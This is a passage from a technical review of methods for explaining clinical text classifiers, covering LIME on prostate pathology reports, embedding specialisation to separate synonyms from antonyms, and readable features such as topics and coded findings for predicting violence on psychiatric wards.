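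### What the autoencoder seemed to encode best

Sushil and colleagues also tried to explain the embedding itself by checking which words the first layer of the autoencoder reconstructed most accurately. These were misspellings and fragments such as *stumnz* and *jajhnx*, while common words like *man*, *wife* and *bleed* were among the least accurately reconstructed. The rank correlation between a word's frequency and its reconstruction error was 0.87.

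They suggest that the network may have memorised the rare words, or that common words are harder to predict. The second explanation seems enough. If a word occurs in 5 of the 24,650 patients' notes, with a value of 1 each time, a network that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of about 0.0002. For a word in half of the notes, the best constant prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. So a very low error doesn't show that the patient's vector contains information about *stumnz*.

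### Concept codes with "present" and "absent"

The concept codes were significantly worse than word counts at predicting death in hospital, death within a year and gender, and no better at any other task, even though they handle negation before classification. They should suit explanations well, because "fever, absent" is easier to read than *fever* and *no* in different places on a list. But Sushil and colleagues conclude that extracting the codes isn't worth the extra work for tasks like these.

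Assertion status may still be useful for prediction, because switching to codes also removed every word that wasn't a problem, treatment or test, including *expired*, *she* and *his*. The F-score for gender fell from 0.98 to 0.75, which can hardly be due to negation. The extraction software also makes mistakes, which affect the classifier. A fairer test would compare the same codes with and without their labels, or add the labelled codes to the words instead of replacing the words.

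### The step to paragraph vectors

Sushil and colleagues say that their method would also work for doc2vec, but they left this to future work. The difficulty is in computing the second factor in the chain rule, the derivative of the patient's vector with respect to the word counts. An autoencoder computes the vector from the counts with a fixed formula that is easy to differentiate, but doc2vec has no such formula for its vector $d$.

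In principle there is a way around this. With distributed bag of words, training minimises $\sum_i z_i\,\ell_i(d)$, where $z_i$ is the count of word $i$ and $\ell_i(d)$ is the penalty for predicting that word badly. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. Adding a little of word $i$ shifts the minimum, and differentiating that condition gives the shift:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial z_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(d), \qquad H = \sum_j z_j\,\nabla^2 \ell_j(d)$$

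Multiplying this by the classifier's sensitivity to $d$ would give a score for each word, as with the autoencoder. This method assumes that training has reached a minimum, but doc2vec stops after a set number of passes and samples words at random. The Utrecht violence classifiers would be well suited to testing the method, and the results could be checked by deleting words.

### Gleason scores and LIME

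*Classification of noisy free-text prostate cancer pathology reports using natural language processing* (Dhrangadhariya, Otálora and colleagues, 2021) explained a classifier built on paragraph vectors using LIME, which scores words by deleting them at random. The task was to tell high-grade from low-grade prostate cancer in 404 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection.

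Pathologists grade this cancer with the Gleason score, which adds the grades, usually from 3 to 5, of the two most common growth patterns in the tissue. The researchers counted a total above 7 as high-grade and took the labels from the diagnoses in the reports themselves. The classifier therefore had to recover a grade that the pathologist had often written down, rather than judge a tumour. It worked from scanned pages that the text-recognition software had garbled.

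The best combination, distributed bag of words with logistic regression, had an average F1 of 0.86 over the two classes, compared with 0.69 for the best result from weighted word counts. From the reported precision and recall, the classifier seems to have found 27 of the 34 high-grade reports in the test set, with 4 false positives, so a handful of reports could change the result noticeably. The reported AUC of 0.854 equals the average recall of the two classes, as happens when the AUC is computed from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. It therefore isn't comparable with the AUCs from Utrecht.

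Dhrangadhariya and colleagues show LIME's output for four reports. For one high-grade report, LIME highlighted *4*, *5* and *9*, which fits a Gleason score of 4 + 5 = 9. For a low-grade report, it highlighted *3*, *4* and *7*, which fits 3 + 4 = 7. But for another high-grade report, it highlighted *right*, *left* and *prostatic* as evidence of low-grade cancer, and elsewhere it gave weight to *excision*. The researchers conclude that paragraph vectors are feasible and reliable for this task, but note that the classifier missed strong diagnostic terms and that LIME's settings need examining.

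Four examples can't support a conclusion about reliability, and the sensible ones are less clear than they look. The digit *4* appears in both high-grade and low-grade scores, so its meaning depends on the other digits. LIME also treated each report as a bag of words, so a highlighted *4* could have come from a tumour measurement. Pathologists consider a score of 4 + 3 more serious than 3 + 4, but "primary grade 4, secondary grade 3" and "primary grade 3, secondary grade 4" contain the same words, so distributed bag of words can't distinguish them, and a list of highlighted digits would look the same too. (The study put both in the low-grade class, so this didn't affect its accuracy.)

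The odd examples could have two causes. The classifier may have responded to *left* and *right*, perhaps because low-grade reports described the two sides of the prostate in a particular way. In that case, LIME's explanation was faithful and the classifier had learned something irrelevant. Or the highlights may be partly noise, since paragraph vectors vary from run to run. Repeating the explanation with different random seeds would help tell which.

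The researchers also removed NLTK's English stop words, which include *no* and *not*. This reduces "no seminal vesicle invasion" to "seminal vesicle invasion", so the classifier receives the same words whether the pathologist found invasion or ruled it out. If LIME highlighted *invasion*, a urologist would assume that the cancer had spread, even if the pathologist had written the opposite.

Dhrangadhariya and colleagues suggest that extracting individual facts from such reports might be better than classifying the whole text. By 2025, Spaanderman and colleagues were using language models to extract facts from pathology and radiology reports. An extracted Gleason score can still be wrong, but a pathologist can check it against the sentence it came from.

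## Can dictionaries and medical ontologies teach embeddings the missing distinctions?

Dictionaries can teach embeddings to separate antonyms from synonyms, at least for the words they list. Medical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of medical concepts and the links between them, have mostly taught embeddings which terms are synonyms. Researchers have tested the resulting embeddings on word pairs, concept names and a few classification tasks, but they haven't tested whether these embeddings make explanations of a classifier more faithful.

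Specialisation means using outside knowledge to change an embedding so that closeness tracks one chosen relation, such as synonymy. The methods differ mainly in which pairs they pull together and which they push apart.

### Pulling synonyms together

Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, introduced the simplest method. Retrofitting starts from finished word vectors and a list of linked words, such as synonyms. It looks for new vectors $q_i$ that stay near the original vectors $\hat q_i$ and also lie near the new vectors of the words they are linked to, by minimising

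$$\Psi = \sum_i \Big[\alpha_i \lVert q_i-\hat q_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

Setting the derivative for one word to zero gives the update rule:

$$q_i = \frac{\alpha_i\,\hat q_i+\sum_j \beta_{ij}\,q_j}{\alpha_i+\sum_j\beta_{ij}}$$

So each new vector is a weighted average of the word's original vector and the current vectors of its synonyms.

Suppose *pain* has the vector (1, 0), *ache* has (0, 1), the list links them, and all the weights are equal. The program first updates *pain* to the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5). It then updates *ache* to the average of its original vector (0, 1) and the new vector for *pain*, which is (0.25, 0.75). This raises their cosine from 0 to 0.89. The vectors settle over further rounds at (2/3, 1/3) for *pain* and (1/3, 2/3) for *ache*, with a cosine of 0.8. Faruqui and colleagues found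 ten rounds enough in practice.

Retrofitting with links from the Paraphrase Database raised the accuracy of one set of skip-gram vectors from 85% to 96% on an 80-question test, where each question asks for the best synonym among four words. The database pairs English words that share a translation in another language, such as *jailed* and *imprisoned*. Links from FrameNet, which groups words by the kind of situation they describe, made several scores worse. Retrofitting pulls all linked words together, including *push* and *growth*, which FrameNet puts in the same group.

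Retrofitting has no mechanism for separating antonyms. Every term in the objective penalises distance, so no term can push *calm* away from *agitated*. If *calm* has no links, the sums in its update rule are empty and it keeps its original vector. *Agitated* may move towards *restless*, but whether that takes it away from *calm* depends on where *restless* is. Linking the two words as antonyms would pull them together.

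### Pushing antonyms apart

Counter-fitting, from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adds the missing push. With $d = 1-\cos$ as the distance between two words, $A$ as the list of antonym pairs and $S$ as the list of synonym pairs, it minimises

$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max(0,\,1-d'_{uw})+\sum_{(u,w)\in S}d'_{uw}+\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max(0,\,d'_{ij}-d_{ij})$$

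Here $d'$ is the distance after the change, $d$ is the distance before it, and $N(i)$ is the set of words that were initially close to word $i$. The first sum pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles. The second pulls synonyms together, and the third penalises any increase in a word's distance from its old neighbours. If *calm* and *agitated* start with a cosine of 0.96, their distance is 0.04 and the pair adds 0.96 to the first sum. This contribution falls to 0 when their cosine reaches 0.

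With GloVe vectors, the correlation with the similarity ratings in SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 for retrofitting. Antonyms from WordNet alone raised it to 0.52, and synonyms from the Paraphrase Database alone raised it to 0.46. The nearest neighbours of *expensive* had included *cheaper* and *inexpensive*, but afterwards they were *costly*, *pricy*, *overpriced*, *pricey* and *afford*.

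This is almost what a ward needs from a list of neighbours, but the cost function stops pushing words apart once their cosine reaches 0, which is roughly where unrelated words are. *Calm* would then be about as far from *agitated* as *invoice* is. It would no longer be listed as a near-synonym of *agitated*, but the cosine wouldn't show that the two words describe the same thing about a patient.

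A year later came Attract-Repel, by Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*. Instead of pushing antonyms to a fixed distance, it compares each pair with the other words in a small batch. For antonyms with vectors $x$ and $y$, the cost is

$$\max(0,\;\delta+x\cdot y-x\cdot t_x)+\max(0,\;\delta+x\cdot y-y\cdot t_y)$$

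where $t_x$ is the vector in the batch farthest from $x$, $t_y$ is the one farthest from $y$, and the developers set the margin $\delta$ to 0. Suppose the farthest word from *agitated* in the batch is *invoice*, with a product of −0.05. The first term for *agitated* and *calm* is then 0.96 + 0.05, or 1.01, and it reaches 0 only when *calm* is at least as far away as *invoice*. In principle, opposites therefore end up farther apart than unrelated words, so a cosine could tell the two cases apart. A matching cost pulls synonyms closer to each other than to their nearest rivals in the batch, and a third term keeps every vector near its original position.

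The table shows correlations for the same GloVe vectors as a starting point, but with a re-rated version of SimLex-999, so the starting score differs from the 0.41 above.

| Word pairs used | Counter-fitting | Attract-Repel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| English synonyms | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| English antonyms | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both, plus pairs in and across three other languages | 0.53 | 0.71 |

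The antonyms add 0.09 to Attract-Repel's score even though there were only about 5,000 antonym pairs, compared with 640,000 synonym pairs. Translations help because two English words with the same translation are probably synonyms, even if the English list doesn't pair them.

Most of the final SimLex-999 score can be obtained from the lists of word pairs alone, without vectors learned from text. When Mrkšić and colleagues replaced the word vectors with random numbers and applied Attract-Repel with the English pairs, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.54. When they started from skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, it rose from 0.32 to 0.61. SimLex-999 consists of common words that general dictionaries cover well, so a high score on it is weak evidence about words that no list contains.

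Some of the benefit does spread beyond the lists. The counter-fitting study examined 17 word pairs that had badly wrong similarity scores in Paragram, an embedding that was already specialised. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including five that were on neither list. One was *violent* and *angry*, which had been too far apart. Paragram's score on the whole of SimLex-999 rose from 0.69 to 0.74, but that figure means little because, as the Attract-Repel study points out, Paragram's developers had chosen its settings using the same test.

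### Building the contrast into training

Retrofitting and its successors repair an embedding after training. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym–Synonym Distinction*, changed the training itself. For each word $w$ and each context word $c$, they added to the skip-gram objective

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{u}\cos(w,u)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{v}\cos(w,v)$$

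where $u$ runs over the synonyms of $w$ that also occur with $c$, $v$ runs over the antonyms that do, and $n_S$ and $n_A$ turn the sums into averages. Training tries to make the total as large as possible. In ordinary skip-gram, "appeared agitated" and "appeared calm" pull both adjectives towards the same context vector. With the extra term, the fact that *calm* also occurs with *appeared* becomes a reason to push it away from *agitated*.

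Training used 14.5 billion words of web text, 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs. The resulting embeddings scored 0.59 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.38 for ordinary skip-gram. In a test of how well cosine similarity separated antonyms from synonyms, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives, from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs and from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns.

The result for adjectives is encouraging, because many of the opposites that matter on a psychiatric ward are adjectives. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they removed the test pairs from the training lists. If they didn't, part of the 0.90 measures how well the embedding reproduces pairs it was trained on. The improvement was also smallest for nouns, which often name clinical symptoms.

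### Similarity for one task, relatedness for another

All these methods assume that the user wants similarity. In *Specializing Word Embeddings for Similarity or Relatedness*, Kiela, Hill and Clark (2015) specialised skip-gram vectors for each. For similarity they used a thesaurus of almost 80,000 words, and for relatedness they used words that volunteers had associated with a cue. They either added word pairs from these sources to the training text as extra contexts ("joint training") or trained on them in a second stage.

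| Embedding | Synonym questions (80) | News articles sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary skip-gram | 77.5% | 83.96% |
| Thesaurus, joint training | 80.0% | 83.56% |
| Associations, joint training | 66.25% | 84.82% |
| Thesaurus, second stage | 88.75% | 84.55% |
| Associations, second stage | 80.0% | 84.56% |

The embedding that was best at sorting news by topic got only 53 of the 80 synonym questions right, fewer than ordinary skip-gram, while the best one for synonyms got 71. Kiela and colleagues conclude that topic classification benefits from relatedness, since knowing that *dog* goes with *cat* is more useful for identifying a document's topic than knowing that *dog* means *canine*.

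Their evidence is stronger for synonyms than for topics. In sorting news, the associations beat the thesaurus by more than a percentage point under joint training, but the two did equally well with a second stage of training. The news task also doesn't require distinguishing opposites. Predicting violence might benefit from information that agitation and insomnia tend to occur together, and also that *calm* is the opposite of *agitated*.

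If dictionaries and medical ontologies can add the missing distinctions to embeddings, a hospital might use one embedding for prediction and another to explain the result. The second would produce cleaner lists of synonyms, but those lists would describe vectors that the classifier never received.

### Using the whole hierarchy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic enrichment of neural word embeddings*, add WordNet's hierarchy of categories to the synonyms and antonyms. Earlier methods that used the hierarchy often demanded the same gap for every pair. In their method, called dynamic fitting, the gap depends on how close two words are in the hierarchy. For a word $w$, a related word $w^+$ and an unrelated word $w^-$, the cost is

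$$\max\big(0,\;s(w,w^+)+\cos(w,w^-)-\cos(w,w^+)\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity computed from WordNet. In their example, *tiger* has a similarity of 0.85 with *mammal* and 0.55 with the broader *animal*, so the cost pulls *tiger* more strongly towards *mammal*.

On SimLex-999, the method raised GloVe's score from 0.37 to 0.78 and the score of vectors derived from BERT from 0.55 to 0.78. These are among the highest scores on that test, though an earlier method with two hand-chosen gaps did equally well. For GloVe and two other fixed embeddings, leaving out the hierarchy lowered the score by 0.06 on average, leaving out the antonyms as well lowered it by another 0.08, and leaving out the synonyms too lowered it by another 0.44.

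The more useful results for explanations come from a test in which a small neural network classified the relation between two words. With specialised vectors from the language model GPT-2, Yang and colleagues report a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.52 for antonyms. The network labelled only 18 of the 360 antonym pairs as synonyms, but it labelled 124 as unrelated. The precision of 0.92 also excludes unrelated pairs. Including them lowers it to 0.47, because almost half of the pairs that the network labelled as antonyms were unrelated words.

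Pushing opposites apart may have made them resemble unrelated pairs, as the cost function of counter-fitting would suggest. Yang and colleagues don't give the breakdown for the unaltered vectors, which would show whether this is the cause. Their word analogy results also suggest it. One question was which word relates to *long* as *small* relates to *large*. With unaltered GloVe vectors, the answer was *short*. After dynamic fitting, the top answers were *smaller*, *slim* and *tiny*. Accuracy on such questions fell from 20% to below 1%, although a different cost function for antonyms raised it to about 40%. So a method can improve the ranking of similarities while losing the information that pairs each word with its opposite.

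### Radiology reports and the negative cosines

Banerjee, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Word Embeddings of Free-Text Radiology Reports*, reported embeddings in which antonyms had negative cosine similarities, which would be an unusual success. They trained word2vec on 10,000 head CT reports from Stanford after changing the text.

1. A program removed very common and very rare words and joined frequent pairs, so that *midline shift* became a single word.
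2. It found negations by matching strings and attached them to everything they covered. "No acute hemorrhage, infarction, or mass" became three separate items, one for each negated finding.
3. It replaced general terms with labels from a clinical word list. For example, *suspicion*, *probable* and *possible* all became one label for risk.
4. It replaced terms for bleeding with *hemorrhage*, using synonyms and subtypes from RadLex, an ontology of radiology terms. *Apoplexy*, *contusion* and *hematoma* all became *hemorrhage*.

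The published antonyms have cosines between −0.07 and −0.28. Seven of the eight pairs match a finding with its negation, such as *infarction* and the item for "no acute infarction". The eighth is *large* and "not enlarged", so none is a pair of opposite words like *calm* and *agitated*. The negative cosines therefore come from the second and third steps, which gave the negated findings their own names, not from RadLex. Negated findings probably also have different neighbours, because radiologists list them together in reports of normal scans.

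That is still useful. If "denies pain" and *pain* are separate items, then "denies pain, reports insomnia" and "reports pain, denies insomnia" no longer contain the same items, and even a method that ignores word order can tell them apart. But this depends on the program finding the negation correctly, and it doesn't help with opposites expressed without a negating word.

The same study includes an accidental test of how embeddings represent findings that occur together. *Hemorrhage* had a cosine of 0.959 with *intraventricular hemorrhage*, a type of bleeding, and 0.958 with *rightward midline shift*, which means that something, often a bleed, has pushed the brain sideways. Banerjee and colleagues list both among "synonyms/closely associated words". A radiologist would never swap these two terms, but their cosines with *hemorrhage* are nearly identical.

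RadLex itself made little difference to classification. The classifiers sorted reports by how confident the radiologist had been about a bleed, and the best one's F1 rose from 87.8% to 89.1% with RadLex. On 238 test reports, the matching rise in recall amounts to about three reports. The replacements can also make explanations misleading, because a display may highlight *hemorrhage* where the radiologist wrote *contusion* (a bruise).

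### MeSH and the UMLS

*BioWordVec, improving biomedical word embeddings with subword information and MeSH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) takes its outside knowledge from MeSH, the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical articles. BioWordVec treats MeSH as a network of 28,436 headings and follows the links at random, recording the name of each heading it passes. A walk might read "lymphoproliferative disorders, lymphoma, …". FastText then trains on these sequences as if they were sentences, together with the titles and abstracts of 27.6 million articles.

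On UMNSRS, the walks raised the correlation with doctors' ratings from 0.654 to 0.657 for similarity and from 0.607 to 0.617 for relatedness. On 1,068 pairs of sentences from clinical notes, they raised it from 0.770 to 0.771. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MeSH matters more for journal articles than for clinical notes. Most of BioWordVec's advantage over earlier embeddings seems to come from fastText's use of word parts.

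The walks are unlikely to separate opposites, because the program follows links regardless of their type and a hierarchy often puts opposites side by side. MeSH lists both hyperthyroidism and hypothyroidism under thyroid diseases, so a walk can pass through both. The study doesn't test antonyms. One of its examples of improvement is a higher cosine between *atherosclerosis* and *angina*, a disease and a symptom it can cause. This helps if the goal is to capture relatedness, but it makes a list of neighbours harder to read as a list of synonyms.

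Yu, Wallace and colleagues (2017) applied retrofitting to the UMLS in *Retrofitting Concept Vector Representations of Medical Concepts*. They first replaced the text of PubMed abstracts with sequences of UMLS concept codes and trained word2vec on those, so each concept got one vector whatever name the writer had used. They then retrofitted the vectors with one type of link at a time. The table gives correlations on UMNSRS for some link types.

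| Links used | Example of a link | Similarity | Relatedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.639 | 0.585 |
| Sibling | *acne*, *skin cancer* | 0.601 | 0.530 |
| Parent | *asthma*, *bronchial disease* | 0.632 | 0.561 |
| Synonym | *diarrhea*, *dysentery* | 0.654 | 0.599 |
| Related, possibly synonymous | *asthma*, *wheezing* | 0.657 | 0.609 |
| Other | *ciprofloxacin*, *Cipro 250 mg tablet* | 0.683 | 0.604 |

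The best combinations reached 0.689 for similarity and 0.624 for relatedness. Sibling links made the results worse, which fits the problem with hierarchies, since siblings can be as different as acne and skin cancer. Some of the links that helped are also questionable. They connect wheezing with asthma, although wheezing is a symptom of asthma, and dysentery with diarrhoea, although dysentery is a particular, serious kind of diarrhoea. Retrofitting with such links brings the embedding closer to the doctors' ratings but also pulls a symptom towards a disease.

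The file of links that Yu and colleagues used has 13 categories, none for antonyms. Their study scores pairs of symptoms separately, with correlations of up to 0.67 for similarity and 0.73 for relatedness. They don't report the corresponding scores without retrofitting, so they don't show how much the UMLS helped. A correlation over all symptom pairs also doesn't show whether two symptoms that often occur together end up farther apart than two names for the same symptom.

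### Encoders trained on medical synonyms

SapBERT, by Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, uses the UMLS on a far larger scale. It takes a version of BERT and applies contrastive training to 11.8 million pairs of names for the same concept, such as *hydroxychloroquine* and its brand name *Plaquenil*. Most pairs are easy because the names are spelled alike, so the program looks for hard cases. Within each batch it keeps a name $a$, a correct partner $p$ and a wrong one $n$ only if

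$$\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert > \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert+\lambda$$

where $f$ gives the vector and $\lambda$ is a margin. These are the cases in which a name for something else is closer than a true synonym. Without this selection, accuracy on one test fell from 67% to 52%.

Liu and colleagues tested SapBERT on entity linking, which means matching a phrase to the right concept in a medical vocabulary, by taking the nearest name. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.0% for disease names in journal abstracts, and from 42.5% to 70.5% for phrases that patients had written on a drug-review site. This is good evidence on synonyms, because a term that is only related counts as an error. If a patient writes "scratchy throat" and the nearest name is *cough*, the answer is wrong. Confusing symptoms that occur together therefore lowers accuracy, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors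 were of that kind, and they didn't test antonyms separately.

SapBERT should push *hyperthyroidism* away from *hypothyroidism* whenever both are in a batch, since they name different concepts, but that will seldom happen. Each batch holds 256 of the 11.8 million pairs, training goes through the pairs once, and no concept has more than 50 of them. If the batches are random, two particular concepts have at most about a 5% chance of ever appearing in the same batch. The model therefore has to learn the difference between *hyper-* and *hypo-* from other examples. It may well do so, but this study did not test that.

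Another model, UmlsBERT, uses UMLS synonyms while learning to fill in blanks. *UBERT* (2022) describes it as predicting every word linked to the hidden word's concept, not just the hidden word. UmlsBERT scored 77.0% on the disease names before SapBERT's training and 91.2% after it, so comparing names directly seems much more effective. *Biomedical Entity Linking for Dutch* (2024) applies SapBERT's approach to Dutch, the language of the Utrecht notes. Matching *onrustig* to a concept for restlessness would be useful there, but it is a different task from predicting violence.

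### Words and opposites that the lists leave out

Even the UMLS doesn't solve the problem of missing words. *Improving medical term embeddings using UMLS Metathesaurus* could use only 306 of the 566 similarity pairs in UMNSRS, because its vocabulary lacked at least one term in each of the others. Clinical notes also contain local abbreviations and misspellings that are in no vocabulary. Retrofitting leaves the vectors for those words unchanged. The same embedding can therefore have a corrected neighbourhood for *agitated* and an uncorrected one for a ward's own shorthand for it, and a clinician can't see which neighbourhoods have been corrected.

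Antonyms are even scarcer. WordNet gives *good* 31 synonyms but only two antonyms, so Nguyen and colleagues had to count the synonyms of *bad* and *evil* as opposites too in one of their methods. The Attract-Repel study had 5,000 antonym pairs for English but only 2,000 for German and 1,000 for Russian. A general dictionary is unlikely to pair *euthymic* with *dysphoric*, and the UMLS links have no category for opposites.

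Clinicians could write the missing list themselves. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* did something similar for a program that helps people find restaurants. It treated all the values of each setting as antonyms, including cuisines such as *Chinese* and *Indian*, because a user who asks for one doesn't want the other. Accuracy at tracking what users wanted rose from 72.5% with ordinary GloVe vectors to 73.4% with the counter-fitted ones. A psychiatric department might need only a few hundred pairs to cover the scales its staff use.

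The restaurant example also shows that whether two words are opposites depends on the purpose. *Chinese* and *Indian* are not opposites in a travel guide. *Positive* and *negative* exclude each other in a laboratory report, but in notes about schizophrenia, "positive symptoms" include hallucinations, "negative symptoms" include social withdrawal, and many patients have both. A method that gives each word one vector has to move *positive* and *negative* apart in every context or in none. Counter-fitting moves them apart because it treats two words as antonyms if any of their senses are.

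Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019), in *Relational Word Embeddings*, object more generally that adding outside knowledge to an embedding mixes similarity with other kinds of relatedness. They leave the ordinary embedding unchanged and train a second one to capture how words are related. For each pair of words that often share a sentence, they average the vectors of the words that occur between them. They then train new word vectors from which a small network can predict that average.

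This needs no dictionary, and it uses some of the evidence that skip-gram throws away, such as the *to* in "from agitated to calm". But the program ignores which word came first, and it learns only from pairs of words that appear together in at least 25 sentences of the training text. Almost a million pairs in Wikipedia met that threshold, but one hospital's notes would have far fewer.

### Would the explanations be any better?

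Specialisation could change what a classifier learns. A linear classifier needs large weights to separate words whose vectors are close together, so moving *calm* and *agitated* apart would make the classifier more likely to use the contrast between them instead of their shared topic.

The closest evidence comes from Faruqui and colleagues, who trained a logistic regression on averaged word vectors to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Retrofitting the vectors with the Paraphrase Database raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the vectors, but one combination of vectors and word list lowered it by 0.3 points. The gains are small, the method doesn't use antonyms, and accuracy doesn't show which words the classifier relied on.

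None of these studies specialised a paragraph vector either. The vector for a whole note comes from its own training, so changing the word vectors afterwards doesn't change it. For a classifier like the ones in Utrecht, the developers would have to build the contrast into doc2vec's training, compute new vectors for all the notes and retrain the classifier.

Changing only the list of neighbours would be much easier but would give a worse explanation. Suppose the classifier keeps its original embedding, and a program looks up the words nearest to *agitated* in a counter-fitted one. The display would show *restless* and leave out *calm*, the clinician's only visible sign that something was wrong. The clinician could then conclude that the classifier responds to agitation, but the list would be the same if the classifier responded only to the topic.

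A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, once on the original embedding and once on a specialised one, and then replace *agitated* with *calm* in the same set of notes. If the predicted risk falls clearly with the second classifier but hardly changes with the first, the antonym list has changed what the classifier responds to, and it is safer to read a highlighted *agitated* as a response to agitation itself. The test should include opposites that were not on any list, because a good SimLex-999 score is least informative about those.

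## Can a classifier be given features that clinicians can read?

A classifier can use features that clinicians can read, often with only a small loss of accuracy. But readable features don't always distinguish *calm* from *agitated*. Coded findings and answers to specific questions do this best, while topics tend to group the two words together. A program also has to derive each feature from the note, so a readable feature can still be wrong about the patient.

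### Topics

A topic model uses a collection of notes to estimate how likely each word is within each topic and what share of each note belongs to each topic. People name a topic by reading its most probable words. A logistic regression can then use each note's topic shares as features, with one weight per topic.

Rijcken and colleagues turned topics into features in two ways. One uses a topic's full share of the document, to which every word in the vocabulary can contribute. The other takes a topic's 20 most probable words and adds up the probabilities of those that occur in the document. Suppose these 20 words include *agitated* with a probability of 0.06, *calm* with 0.05 and *slept* with 0.04. The note "Patient agitated overnight, slept badly" then scores 0.10 on this topic, and the same note with *calm* in place of *agitated* scores 0.09. The classifier has only one weight for the topic,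 so it treats the two notes almost alike.

The study used the Dutch violence data and 17 algorithms, nine of them variants of three related methods. The researchers trained 16 of the algorithms with 5 to 100 topics, ten times at each setting. The last algorithm sets the number of topics automatically, so they ran it just ten times, for a total of 3,210 models. Each model got an interpretability score, the product of coherence (how well the words in a topic support each other) and diversity (the share of distinct words in all the topics' word lists combined).

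Interpretability and predictive performance didn't correlate across all the models. The best AUC was slightly below 0.8, about the same as the best earlier result on these data, so using topics reduced accuracy very little here. But that result came from latent semantic analysis using the weights of every word, so a clinician who reads a list of 20 words sees only part of each feature. Rijcken and colleagues therefore recommend the 20-word version.

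A high interpretability score doesn't mean that a topic stands for one finding. Coherence builds on NPMI, a normalised version of the PMI that skip-gram approximates:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

Here $P$ is the share of 110-word stretches of text that contain the word or the pair. Suppose *agitated*, *calm* and *restless* each occur in 10% of the stretches. Nurses often write things like "agitated in the evening, calm after medication", so *agitated* and *calm* occur together in 5%, which gives an NPMI of 0.54. *Agitated* and *restless* occur together in only 1%, because a nurse who has used one has little need for the other, and their NPMI is 0. In this example, a topic that mixes a symptom with its opposite scores higher than one that groups synonyms. Topics that group co-occurring symptoms also score higher.

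A high value for the mixed topic would show that the notes often discussed agitation, but a clinician would probably name the topic "agitation" and read the value as a sign that the patient was agitated. Rijcken and colleagues acknowledge that coherence doesn't always match human judgement, and ask what information the classifier uses if incoherent topics predict violence just as well as coherent ones.

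### Coded findings

A coded finding such as "agitation, absent" is much more specific than a topic. A program usually produces it in four steps.

1. It finds the words in the note that name a symptom, disease, test or treatment.
2. It matches them to a concept in a vocabulary such as the UMLS, so that synonyms get the same code.
3. It assigns an assertion status by looking for cues such as *no*, *denies* and *possible*, and deciding how far each cue reaches.
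4. It combines the mentions from all the patient's notes. This needs a rule for conflicts, for instance when the patient was agitated on Monday but not on Tuesday.

The first two steps take a lot of work in a language without a large medical vocabulary. In *Interpretable Segmentation of Medical Free-Text Records Based on Word Embeddings* (2019), Dobrakowski, Mykowiecka and colleagues extracted common phrases from 220,000 descriptions of visits to Polish clinics. They labelled 4,800 of the phrases by hand with categories such as "disease" or "test", and added almost 10,000 names of medicines and supplements. The resulting terms covered 82% of the words in the doctors' interview notes and 87% in the examination notes. The program discarded the rest, including misspellings and rare medical terms, and didn't record assertion status.

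Dobrakowski and colleagues then trained GloVe vectors on the extracted terms, treating all terms from the same visit as context. In the interview notes, the terms nearest to *cough* were *runny nose*, *sore throat* and *fever*. The embedding therefore gave similar vectors to symptoms that had been extracted as separate findings. To keep them distinct, the classifier has to receive each finding as a separate feature.

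Coded findings can recover all three distinctions if each is a separate feature. *Pain* and *ache* share a code, agitation and insomnia have different codes, and "agitation, present" differs from "agitation, absent". The word *calm* needs either its own code or a rule that maps it to "agitation, absent". Inferring *calm* from "agitation, absent" would be risky, because a patient can be neither calm nor agitated.

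Extraction errors carry over into the explanation. Suppose a program reads "denies pain, reports insomnia" and applies *denies* to the whole sentence. The classifier receives "insomnia, absent" and lowers its estimate of the patient's risk. An explanation that lists "insomnia, absent" as a reason is faithful, because the classifier did use that feature, but the feature is wrong. Removing the feature and measuring the change in the output wouldn't reveal the mistake. If a program gets 95% of findings right and its errors are independent, a list of five findings contains at least one error 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Linking each finding to its source sentence would let the clinician check it.

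Errors can also distort what the classifier learns. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge from hospital notes whether patients had each of ten common diagnoses, then trained a linear model on the answers to predict readmission within 30 days. Coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) was one of the most important features in this model, but not in the same kind of model trained on the diagnosis codes from the patients' records. The researchers suspect that the language model's errors caused the difference. If so, a cardiologist who read the weights could draw a conclusion about heart disease from a feature that didn't measure it well.

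Coded findings can also lower accuracy, since they leave out everything the vocabulary doesn't cover. In the intensive-care study described earlier, they were no better than word counts on any task and worse on several.

### Named directions in the embedding

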